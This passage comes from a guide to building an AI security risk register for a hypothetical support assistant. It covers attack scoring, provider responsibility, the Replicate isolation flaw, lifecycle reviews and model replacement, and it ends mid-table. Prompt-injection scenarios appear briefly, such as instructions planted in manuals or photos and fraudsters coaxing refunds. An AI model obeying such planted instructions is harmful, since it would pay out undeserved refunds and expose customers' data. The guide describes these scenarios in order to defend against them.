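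The scoring method is adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. It rates each attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact from negligible to critical and keeps only the worst of the four ratings. For example, an attack that opens the windows of a home is "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, but "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the victim inside, so it counts as critical.

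The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each worth 0 to 3 points. The table shows the scores for most of the attacks, before and after a set of proposed defences.

| Factor | What earns 3 points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | The attacker needs little understanding of computers | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | The attack works at any time | 3 | 3 |
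| Knowledge | The attacker needs only public information | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| Victim's involvement | None | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.5** | **1.17** |

An average likelihood score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact to give a risk level. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although their own list shows 10 of 14 at that level, or 71%. With the defences in place, no threat was above medium risk.

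Both averages are just past a boundary. If attackers needed only a computer science graduate's skills to beat the defences, instead of a PhD in AI, expertise would score 2 points. That would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and move the six most serious threats from medium to high.

The "before" scores are well supported, because Nassi and colleagues carried out nearly all the attacks themselves. The "after" scores are their judgement of what an attacker would need, and they did not test the attacks against the full set of defences. A company should therefore test its own controls before entering the lower scores as residual risk.

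The factors are still useful in a register because they make people explain their ratings. Two colleagues who disagree about whether an attack is a 3 or a 4 can compare what equipment and knowledge they think it takes. But "very likely" here means that an attack is easy to carry out, and doesn't indicate how many people will try it.

### Scoring a whole attack path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores complete paths to an attacker's goal, using a hypothetical healthcare assistant as its example. It takes its numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of known flaws from 0 to 10. The exploitability part of a CVSS score depends on whether an attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what access it needs, and whether a legitimate user has to take some action.

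For each step in a path, the researchers find a published flaw that resembles it and borrow its exploitability. If the attacker can choose between several methods, they use the easiest. If the attacker has to complete several steps, they use the hardest. For a prompt injection that changes medical advice, the calculation is:

1. The attacker has to control what goes into the prompt. There are five ways to do this, with exploitability from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest is to take over a user's computer, at 3.89.
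2. The attacker has to inject the instructions, also at 3.89.
3. The hardest step is therefore 3.89.
4. The harm from reaching the goal adds 3.60, which gives 7.5 after rounding up.

Adding the harm only at the end would help with the coffee-machine register's linked rows. When a supplier plants instructions in a manual (R-005) and uses them to get a refund (R-009), scoring the harm in both rows would count the same loss twice.

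The method also shows which controls would make a path harder to exploit. Making all five ways into the prompt more difficult reduces the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding human approval after that doesn't reduce it further, because getting into the prompt is still the hardest step. The paper still describes human approval as a useful last safeguard for dangerous actions.

Scoring an attack path only by its hardest step ignores how many steps it has. If each step independently had a 50% chance of success, a one-step path and a five-step path would get the same score, even though an attacker would complete the one-step path 50% of the time and the five-step path only about 3% of the time.

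Many of the healthcare paths, including ones with very different causes, scored about 7.5. The paper explains that most of them start from the internet, need no special access, and do one main kind of harm. It advises using the scores mainly to compare a path before and after a control is added. But logging and alerts leave exploitability unchanged, because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed. The coffee-machine company's daily refund report (C-04) would therefore appear to have no effect, although it could stop a fraudster from claiming refunds every day for a month.

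### Likelihood when attackers adapt

A company can estimate the likelihood of accidents from its own records. If the assistant misreads 4 order numbers in every 10,000 look-ups and makes 50,000 look-ups a year, the company can expect about 20 mistakes a year. The row's rank does not affect how often the assistant misreads a number.

Attackers can respond to what a company does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because the defender will be prepared for them, the ranking becomes wrong. If the attacker instead picks whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed, any ranking will turn out right, even a random one.

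Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also do research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or protect partly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis recommends defending only against B.

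The table gives the expected number of deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack will work.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Protect partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting against both is better in two of the three cases and has a much lower worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice when the defender doesn't know what the attacker will learn.

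Ezell, a defender of the formula, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider information they don't have.

This problem is especially relevant to a public chatbot because a fraudster can, at almost no expense, try one story after another until the assistant accepts one, then use it to claim a refund. The company can measure part of the risk by running its own attacks. In the earlier example, 3% of test attacks succeeded against one version of the assistant, so with 1,000 similar attempts a year, the company could expect about 30 successes. But from its logs, it can count only the attempts it has recognised so far. If someone posts a working message online, both the number of attempts and the success rate could jump.

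For rows that involve an attacker, the team would therefore do better to record a range and its sources, such as "10 to 300 successful attempts a year, from the June test and this year's logs". It can then prefer controls that work across the whole range, such as making the refund tool check company records.

The team can also check a range against what later happens. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing public hazard warnings on probability forecasts, partly so that forecasters can later measure how good the warnings were. The coffee-machine company could do this on a small scale by comparing the number of undeserved refunds each year with the range it predicted. If it predicted 10 to 30 and found 90, it would know to revise the estimate and look for a new method of attack.

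## Who is responsible for each row when a provider hosts the model

The coffee-machine company can check its estimate of undeserved refunds against its own payment records. It has no such records for the provider's side of the service, because it can't inspect the model's training, its weights or the servers that run it. If one of these fails, the company's customers suffer and will complain to the company. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy.

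### How duties shift with the type of service

Cloud providers sell AI in three main forms. The customer can use a finished application, such as Microsoft Copilot. It can build its own application that sends text to a model the provider runs, such as one on Amazon Bedrock. Or it can rent machines and run a model on them itself. The table combines the divisions of duties that CoSAI, AWS's *Securing generative AI* and Microsoft describe.

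| Duty | Finished application | Hosted model | Model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what data to send and who may use the system | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Write the application and its system prompt | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Check that nobody has tampered with the model's files | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Run and update the software that serves the model | Provider | Provider | Customer |
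| Secure the physical machines and keep customers apart | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The provider and the customer must both act to fix some vulnerabilities. Google Cloud supplies ready-made containers and machine images for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and releases new versions when it learns of vulnerabilities. Customers must make sure their services use the latest version. A row for such a flaw should therefore stay open until the customer has upgraded, even if Google has already released the fix.

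Microsoft recommends starting with finished applications, which need the least expertise and leave the customer with the least responsibility. That is sensible for a small team, but a leak from a finished application does just as much harm to the people whose data it holds, and the customer has fewer ways to prevent it. AWS points out that the customer can't add controls inside the application and has to judge the provider's controls from design documents and independent auditors' reports.

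### AWS's five scopes

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems by how much of the model and its data the customer owns.

| Scope | What the company uses | AWS's example | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public AI application, on ordinary consumer terms | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas | The data it enters |
| 2 | A business application with AI features, under a contract | A scheduling tool drafts meeting agendas | The data it enters, and any user roles the application offers |
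| 3 | Its own application, built on another company's model | A support chatbot draws on company data | The application and its data |
| 4 | Another company's model, fine-tuned on its own data | A model summarises patient records | The fine-tuning data and fine-tuned model as well |
| 5 | A model it trains from scratch | A model creates slow-motion video | Every aspect of the model |

The coffee-machine company's assistant is in Scope 3. If the company fine-tuned the model on saved conversations, the assistant would move to Scope 4 and the register would need new rows for the tuned model, including one for deletion requests. AWS warns that removing one person's record from a fine-tuned model means repeating the fine-tuning without that record.

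A company in Scope 3 may use a model hosted by a provider, which checks the model's files, or download a published model and run it on rented machines, in which case the company has to do those checks itself. The register should therefore record how the company hosts the model as well as its scope. An assistant that pays refunds also falls under AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which has four scopes based on how much an agent can do without a person.

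### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for every component. In its main example, a prompt injection gets a chatbot to reveal personal data from a database. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes apart, and the application's developer for checking inputs and limiting access to data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot may access and for responding to the incident. The coffee-machine company both develops the application and deploys it, so the company, not the model's developer, is accountable for V-01, the account that can read every order.

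CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. It lists retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared", and its summary table marks the application layer on rented machines as both customer-owned and provider-managed. A team can avoid this overlap by dividing a component until each part has one accountable party. If the provider hosts the document store, for example, the company is accountable for which manuals go into it, and the provider is accountable for keeping other customers out.

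In *SecGenAI*, Haryanto, Lomempow and colleagues (2024) made an early academic attempt to build shared responsibility into the security requirements for a cloud RAG system. They sort requirements into functional, infrastructure and governance groups, but these don't separate the customer's responsibilities from the provider's. The functional group, for example, includes both document retrieval, which the customer of a hosted model controls, and the model, which the customer doesn't control. In their component analysis, they attribute leaks during retrieval partly to weak access controls, and attacks that extract information from the model partly to a lack of adversarial training. The coffee-machine company could fix only the access controls, but the analysis has no column for who should act.

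SecGenAI covers only AWS, and three of its six authors were students at RMIT University in Melbourne. It sets out requirements and recommendations but does not test them on a working system, so it is more useful as a list of topics than as evidence that a particular division of duties works.

### Whether to record what the provider controls

The argument for recording only what the company can change is that every row then leads to work. People learn to ignore open rows when a register is full of entries that nobody can close. Consistent with this view, AWS advises developers to assume that a prompt injection can succeed and that the user can see the whole prompt, and then to limit the damage inside their own application. The coffee-machine company can do that without a row about the model's training, because V-01 and V-02 (the unchecked refunds) already point to the right repairs.

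Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, whose asset method traces what attackers could do to each part of a system, would also record the provider's side. A company using the method describes what an attacker might have been able to do to a component before the company received it, using the same terms as for weaknesses in its own system so that it can combine the two. A register that covered only the company's inputs would omit the possibility that someone had planted a backdoor in the model before the company received it.

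If a team assumed the worst about everything it can't see, almost every attack would be in scope. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow narrower assumptions that the team can justify by the component's origin, its producer's reputation, or properties of the component itself, such as wide use and study by independent researchers. Reputation is the weakest justification, because a respected provider can still misconfigure a server.

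For a hosted model, it is better to record assumptions than to leave them out. The company relies on its provider to keep order details private whether or not it writes this down, and a written assumption gives somebody a reason to check. Too many assumptions could clutter the register, so the team should record one only if it would act differently if it learned the assumption was false. The company would warn its customers if the provider exposed their orders, so the assumption that the provider keeps them private belongs in the register. AWS's questions for suppliers suggest also recording the assumptions that the provider does not train models on the company's data and does not pass the data to other companies.

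### One row in two versions

The register already has V-06, the nine-day fault that let the provider's other customers read some of the company's prompts. The team could add it only after the provider announced it. But the team could have included a row for the same danger from the start, using a new threat, T-07 (another of the provider's customers reads the company's prompts). The table shows this row under each view.

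| Field | Only what the company can change | With the provider's side as an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Row | R-016 | R-016 |
| Threat | T-07 | T-07 |
| Vulnerability | V-07: the assistant sends the model names and addresses that it does not need | V-07 |
| Asset | A-01, order records | A-01, order records |
| Control | C-06: software replaces names and addresses with placeholders before sending (planned) | C-06 |
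| Assumption | No field | ASSUME-01: the provider keeps each customer's prompts separate |
| Accountable party | The company's support software manager | The manager for V-07; the provider for ASSUME-01 |
| Evidence relied on | A test showing that prompts leave with placeholders | The same test; an independent auditor's report on the provider for the year to 30 September 2026 |
| Evidence expires | When the assistant's code next changes | The same for the test; 30 September 2027 for the report |
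| When the row can close | When C-06 works | When the company stops sending order details to the provider |

The first version is easier to finish, but it closes the row too early, because even a prompt with placeholders may reveal what someone bought and why they are complaining. In the second version, C-06 reduces the residual risk and the row stays open.

ASSUME-01 has its own entry in a separate list so several rows can refer to it. It also needs an owner inside the company, because the provider won't update the company's register. That person requests the next auditor's report before the old one expires, and confirms that the auditor examined how customers are separated in the service the company uses. Without an expiry date, the company could still be relying on a 2026 report to support the assumption in 2030.

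CoSAI's minimum list of evidence from a cloud provider includes a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines how well security controls worked over a period. It also includes a summary of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and commitments on responding to incidents. From the model's developer, the list includes adversarial test results and a model card, which describes the model and its limits. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law, so naming the provider in the register doesn't oblige it to do anything. The company should check that the contract requires prompt notice of a fault.

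### Which claims a customer can check

Besides relying on an auditor's report, customers can take some measures themselves, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues examine in *From Models to Services* (November 2026). Their review covers 120 studies of language models sold as services, including 50 proposed defences. Twenty of these protect against a dishonest or prying provider or reseller, but customers can use only six of them without the provider's help. Five of the six change what the customer sends, an approach similar to C-06. The sixth, model equality testing, checks which model is answering.

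To run this test, the customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model made from its published weights. It collects about ten answers to each prompt and compares the two sets statistically. In mid-2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine providers that offered versions of Llama, Meta's open model. Answers from 11 of the services differed from those of Meta's weights. Compressing a model to save memory can also change its answers, so these differences do not prove that any provider secretly swapped the model.

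Passing the test doesn't rule out distortion either. The test's median power was 77.4%, so it would miss a typical distortion about 23% of the time. If the customer ran it twice with fresh answers, the chance of missing the same distortion both times would be about 5% (0.226 × 0.226), but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

| Provider's claim | What the customer can check | What it has to trust |
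|---|---|---|
| The service runs the advertised open model | Model equality testing | That the provider serves the same model between tests |
| The service runs the advertised closed model | Whether answers have drifted from earlier ones | That the earlier answers came from the right model |
| The bill is correct | Whether the total looks unusual | The count of hidden reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer |
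| Customers do not share stored prompts | Response times from two accounts | That a negative result holds for every server |
| Staff do not read prompts | Nothing directly, although it can send less | Almost the whole claim |
| Other customers can't break into the servers | Very little | The provider's tests and its auditor |

Billing is hard to check because the customer pays for hidden tokens, which often outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one.

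Stored prompts are easier to investigate. To save work, a provider may keep its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second reply begins sooner. If customers share this store, one customer can guess the start of another's prompt and use the response time to check the guess. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024, which detected stored prompts at eight and sharing between users at seven of those. The coffee-machine company could test for sharing by sending the same long prompt from two of its own accounts, one after the other, and comparing the response times. The 2024 results are too old to describe any provider today, which is another reason to give evidence an expiry date.

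Only the provider can supply stronger guarantees. Some chips can shield a prompt from the machine's operator and prove which software is running. On one generation of NVIDIA chips, this protection slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, so speed is no longer a good reason to refuse it. Cryptography can hide a prompt from the provider entirely, but one such method took about five minutes to produce each token with a fairly small model.

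Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and OWASP's 2025 list. None required providers to let customers verify which model had processed a request or how many tokens it had used. A company that wants such proof will have to ask for it in the contract.

### The Replicate case

Replicate runs AI models for its customers, including private models that they upload. In January 2024, the security company Wiz told Replicate about a flaw that broke the separation between those customers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* presents it as the second case in a series on AI hosting companies, after Hugging Face. A post on Replicate's blog, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, gives the causes and the repair:

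1. An attacker could upload a malicious model, which Replicate would run in a container on its own infrastructure.
2. The container shared a network namespace, or view of the network, with other parts of Replicate's system.
3. Traffic inside the system was unencrypted, so the malicious model could get at sensitive data.
4. Within 24 hours of the report, Replicate encrypted all internal traffic and removed some of the containers' network privileges.

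According to Wiz, quoted in The Hacker News' *Experts Find Flaw in Replicate AI Service Exposing Customers' Models and Data* (2024), an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of every Replicate customer, though there is no evidence that anyone did. News of the flaw appeared in May, four months after Wiz reported it.

Suppose the coffee-machine company had used a model on Replicate that January. The disclosure would have changed its register as follows:

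- **R-016, order records.** ASSUME-01 was false until the repair. The team records the flaw and checks its saved conversations, as it did for V-06.
- **R-017, saved conversations.** This is a new row, because prompts also contain earlier messages. It links T-07, V-07 and A-04, and depends on ASSUME-01 too.
- **R-018, refund money.** The Hacker News also describes a risk to the reliability of models' outputs. If an outsider could alter an answer on its way back, the assistant might request a refund that no customer had asked for. The team adds this as threat T-08 and links it to V-02 and A-02, with staff approval (C-02) and the daily report (C-04) as controls.

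R-005, in which a supplier adds a file with hidden instructions, would stay the same because it doesn't depend on how Replicate separates its customers. A company with a private model on the platform would need another row, because Wiz warned that an attacker could have queried such models and exposed sensitive training data.

Both versions of R-016 would have helped, though neither would have prevented the flaw or revealed it sooner. C-06 would have replaced names and addresses in the exposed prompts with placeholders, and a search for ASSUME-01 would have found every row to recheck.

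Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws, but Replicate confirmed this one. Wiz also found a similar problem in SAP's AI Core service. Its report, *SAPwned*, states that SAP fixed the problem and that no customer data was compromised. These cases show that isolation can fail at established companies. They don't help much in estimating how often criminals exploit such failures, because researchers found the flaws by looking for them.

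If two providers run the same software, one flaw can break a company's assumptions about both at once, so using two may help less than it seems. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a later flaw in NVIDIA software, CVE-2024-0132, that Wiz researchers worked to fix with both Replicate and another host, DigitalOcean. Ben Sasson and Riancho advise providers not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers, so a company could ask its provider what other barriers it has and record the answer as evidence for ASSUME-01.

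Customers can sometimes spot an isolation fault themselves. Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, found in late 2024, that let several customers share one custom domain name. That name could resolve to an untrusted external address, where someone might have intercepted traffic. A customer using the name could have looked up the address and seen that it didn't belong to Microsoft.

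The provider's isolation separates the coffee-machine company from other companies, but the company is responsible for keeping its own customers apart. Wiz's *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps* advises that customers' saved prompts and answers can share a database if the model can't interact with it and the database restricts access record by record. If the model can interact with it directly, each customer should have their own. At the coffee-machine company, the assistant's account can read everyone's conversations, so R-002 would remain the company's responsibility even if the provider's isolation were perfect.

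## Updating the register from design to retirement

The auditor's report behind ASSUME-01 expires on 30 September 2027, so the coffee-machine company knows when to replace it. Most entries in the register have no expiry date. A developer can widen the assistant's access at any time, and the provider can withdraw the model on its own timetable. Either change makes the register wrong until somebody corrects it.

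### Dividing the lifecycle into stages

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an LLM system into 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. It starts a new stage wherever there is an important change in who could attack, what they could reach or how they could reach it, whereas earlier models mostly follow the order in which engineers work.

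A company that trains its own model needs separate rows for fine-tuning on sample answers and for alignment, in which people rank a model's answers to teach it which ones they prefer. A dishonest data curator could corrupt the samples, but restricting who can edit them would not stop a dishonest reviewer from corrupting the rankings.

They also separate the first delivery of a component from its later updates, which often arrive automatically and without review. This distinction reveals a gap at the coffee-machine company. Under C-03, staff will review each new document before it enters the store, but a supplier could get a harmless manual approved and then replace it. The team adds C-07, a review of every change to an approved document, and links it to the same rows as C-03.

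Batzolis and colleagues derived their stages from earlier literature and have not tested whether teams that use them find more threats. Their framework has 53 parts, including its operational and governance categories, and they suggest that organisations start with just the four layers. A company that rents its AI model mainly controls the 12 stages of the application layer and can cover much of the rest with assumptions about its provider.

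RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from a US research organisation, divides the lifecycle into only four phases. In design, a team has to protect its algorithms, data, staff and computing power. In development, a weakness in the training environment can pass into the live system. In deployment, attackers may steal the model's weights or exploit its programming interfaces, and in operation they can also attack through the inputs they send to the model. RAND sorts controls into 15 families, 11 of which apply in all four phases. Access control is one of the 11, but restricting access to the test system does not restrict access to the live one, so the register needs a separate control for each.

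The table combines these models into eight stages.

| Stage | Changes to the register | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The first assets, threats and rows | Data-flow diagram; the reason for each permission |
| Data collection | Rows for each source of documents or training data | Where each item came from, when, and who approved it |
| Training or model choice | Rows for a model the company trains, or assumptions about one it rents | Training records, or the provider's test results |
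| Testing | Rows for newly found weaknesses; revised likelihoods | The test set, exact versions and results |
| Deployment | Planned controls become working ones; some rows close | A test of each control on the live system |
| Operation | Rows for incidents, new features and newly published flaws | Logs, incident reports and scan results |
| Model replacement | Rows that depend on the model return for testing | Results for the old and new versions |
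| Retirement | Rows close as the company deletes assets and withdraws access | Deletion records; a list of cancelled keys and accounts |

Evidence from the early stages is the easiest to neglect. Batzolis and colleagues mapped 33 requirements from NIST, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 to stages of the lifecycle. Of the 11 requirements for the data and model layers, ten govern decisions, while all 22 for later stages require evidence such as logs and reports. A company could therefore have a full set of deployment documents and no record of why its assistant's account can read every order. If a developer records having copied the permissions from a tool for support staff, a later team will know it can safely restrict them.

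ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends recording at least the source of public training data and when the developer obtained it. Developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and by then they can't determine its source from the model. The same record is useful for manuals in a document store.

### Retirement

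Batzolis and colleagues compare 12 earlier models and frameworks, of which only two extend to decommissioning: ETSI's standard and a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The others do not address what can go wrong after a system shuts down. Batzolis and colleagues warn that someone may then extract data from old model weights, that forgotten keys may still work, and that an attacker may claim the name of a retired model.

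If the company only rents the model, the provider deals with the first danger. The other two apply to the coffee-machine company's assistant. Turning off the program leaves its account with permission to read every customer's orders, so V-01 remains until somebody deletes or restricts the account. If the company gives up the assistant's web address while old emails still link to it, a fraudster could register the address and pose as the assistant.

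Assets can also remain after the assistant is retired. The company may need to keep some saved conversations to answer complaints about refunds, so the rows for A-04 stay open. Those rows need a new owner because the job of managing the assistant no longer exists.

RAND lists decommissioning controls under both design and operation, and retirement is easiest to plan during design. A developer who creates a key can record its purpose in a few seconds. Without that record, staff may be afraid to revoke the key five years later because they don't know what it is for.

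ETSI requires a company that retires a system to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. The team can still keep the register's closed rows if they contain no customer data, passwords or keys. These records will help people understand old incidents and build the next assistant.

### Calendar, triggers or automatic regeneration

In a calendar review, the team checks the whole register at fixed intervals. This catches slow problems that nobody has noticed, such as expired evidence and owners who have left. But if reviews are a year apart and changes happen at random times, a change waits six months on average to be reviewed. Quarterly reviews reduce the wait to about six weeks, still far too long for a flaw like the one in LiteLLM, which attackers were already using when CISA listed it. People who check the same unchanged rows every quarter may also stop reading them.

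AWS recommends defining triggers for a review of the threat model, such as new threat intelligence, or features that significantly change data flows or affect security functions like authentication, authorisation or logging. Triggers direct effort to the parts of the system that have changed. AWS also recommends that the people closest to the application own the threat model and revisit it often, with support from the security team.

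But somebody has to recognise the trigger. The web developer who added a delivery-notes field to the order form probably would not have called it a significant change to the assistant's data flows, but the field created T-04. A provider can also change a model without announcing it. The company should therefore add its own triggers, including provider notices, incidents, failed tests and expired evidence, to AWS's examples.

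The third policy is to regenerate the register automatically. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Threat Modeling 2025* (2025) promotes continuous models that "reflect real-time system changes". Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since running ThreatForest, the attack-tree system, on one application costs about $8, and running it nightly would cost about $2,900 a year.

A fresh list every night would be a poor register, however, because a language model may describe the same threat differently each time, and the software can't then reliably match the new entry to the old number, owner and history. The software also can't find V-03, the missing document review, in the source code. Automation is better suited to facts a computer can check, such as which databases exist, which software versions are running and what each account can read. When one of these facts changes, the software can flag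 the affected rows and leave the decision to a person.

There seem to be no published figures on how quickly registers go out of date under any of these policies. The closest evidence is the growth of the IRS's inventory of AI uses, which gained 116 entries in 34 months, or more than three a month, although some of the increase may reflect better counting.

A company can rely on triggers for most updates to the register and use a quarterly review to measure what the triggers miss. If the review finds that five of 60 entries are wrong and no trigger flagged them, the team can examine the changes behind those errors to see which trigger would have caught them.

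### What current rules require

The EU AI Act has the strongest legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, risk management for a high-risk AI system must be a continuous process throughout its life, with regular and systematic review. The provider must:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks
- consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use
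- use data from monitoring the system after its release to look for other risks
- reduce the remaining risk until it is judged acceptable.

A register can hold much of what Article 9 requires, but the coffee-machine company's would not be enough. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and many of the company's rows are about its own refund money. The support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway, though a system that screens job applicants probably would.

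The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules this year, partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company that follows one of the Act's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published.

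ETSI's standard requires ("shall") organisations to assess the risks whenever they add or change a setting at any stage, but only recommends ("should") that they review their threat models regularly. It also requires them to keep an inventory of their assets, including how the assets connect.

According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI based its standard partly on the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, so a company that already follows the code should find much of the standard familiar.

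### When the provider retires a model version

Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice that it will switch off version A of the model and offers version B instead. The company's register now has 18 rows because the team kept R-017 and R-018 from the Replicate example, since both dangers could arise at any provider. The team searches for every threat and test result that mentions version A, then sorts the rows by the update each one needs.

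| Rows | What could change with version B | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| R-001, R-002, R-004, R-007 to R-012 | How often planted or typed instructions work | Run attacks on both versions |
| R-003, R-006 | How often the assistant misreads an order number | Replay past order look-ups |
| R-015 | How easily a well-informed fraudster persuades the assistant | Have staff play the fraudster |
| R-016 to R-018 | Whether the provider runs version B on a different service | Check that the auditor's report covers that service |
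| R-005, R-013, R-014 | Nothing | Leave them alone |

Replacing the model means that twelve rows need new tests, and seven of these depend on V-01, the account that can read everything. If C-01 were working, the database would block access to another customer's records whichever model was used, and the team would only have to repeat one database test for those seven rows. Controls that don't depend on the model greatly reduce the retesting needed when it is replaced.

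The team has to test version A again before the provider switches it off. TEST-01 had only 200 attacks, too few to tell the two versions apart. The team now writes 2,000 different attacks and calls the set TEST-02, since its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. If the success rates stay at 3% and 5.5%, 60 attacks will succeed against version A and 110 against version B, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

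Mistakes with order numbers are rarer, so testing for them takes more look-ups. At version A's rate, a replay of 10,000 look-ups should produce about four mistakes. Seven mistakes with version B could be chance, but 20 would be a clear warning.

The company should decide what result it will accept before it sees the numbers. The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Without a threshold, a team with 60 days left will be tempted to accept 5.5%.

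If version B fails, the company can't simply stay with version A. It can choose another model, repair V-02 (the unchecked refunds) before the deadline, or turn off refunds through the assistant until the repair is ready.

The old identifiers stay in use when the model changes. T-03, for example, still refers to a misread order number. In the threat-source field, the team gives version A an end date and adds version B with a start date. It keeps version A's test results but marks them as superseded. If a customer complains in May about a refund in February, the team can see which model handled the request and how that model performed in tests.

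A new version can also add rows to the register. Suppose version B can read images and version A could not. A customer could hide instructions in a photo of a broken machine. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need, such as a model's ability to accept several types of input when the system uses only one. The company turns image input off and records the setting as C-08. It adds the threat as T-09, with three rows for refunds, orders and conversations (R-019 to R-021). If somebody later proposes letting customers upload photos, the register will show what C-08 was preventing.

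ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and run new security tests on it. It requires operators to tell users before updating a model, which a shop could do with a notice in the chat window.

### A serious flaw with no public identifier

Teams usually respond to a new flaw by searching for the name of the affected product. That would have worked in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper named the affected algorithms, which were HAWK, a new digital signature method, and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected a system in use, so a team could have dealt with the news in minutes.

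The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 is harder to respond to. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

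*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the main guesses about which algorithms are affected the day before the statement. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main methods websites use to set up encrypted connections, are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves from the wording of US government guidance. Bruce Schneier, another cryptographer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense.

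The register needs an entry that separates what is known from what people suspect. The team adds a provisional vulnerability:

| Field | V-08 |
|---|---|
| Description | The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 |
| Status | Provisional |
| CVE | None published |
| Confirmed | NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected |
| Unconfirmed | P-256; other elliptic curves; RSA |
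| Owner | Head of IT |
| Next review | 5 January 2027, or sooner if officials name an algorithm |

The description of V-08 refers to the announcement, not a guess about the flaw. If the team had called V-08 "P-256 is broken" and the flaw turned out to be in RSA, the team would have had to change what V-08 meant. If officials later describe two separate weaknesses, the team can keep V-08 for the original announcement and give each weakness its own number.

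The entry should also keep this announcement separate from the research Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Soghoian warns that people are confusing the two, and Anthropic says they are unrelated. A team that combined them in one row could conclude that it should avoid the post-quantum standards, which governments want organisations to adopt.

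### Finding the assets behind a provisional row

When nobody has named the algorithm, the team can search for every algorithm that officials have not ruled out. The candidates are all uses of public-key cryptography outside the post-quantum standards. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that share no secret set up an encrypted connection, and lets one prove its identity to the other. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators of sensitive government systems to list their public-key algorithms.

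The asset list already records where each asset is and how it moves. The team adds the type of cryptography at each place, with results like these:

| Place | Assets | Cryptography | Candidate? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
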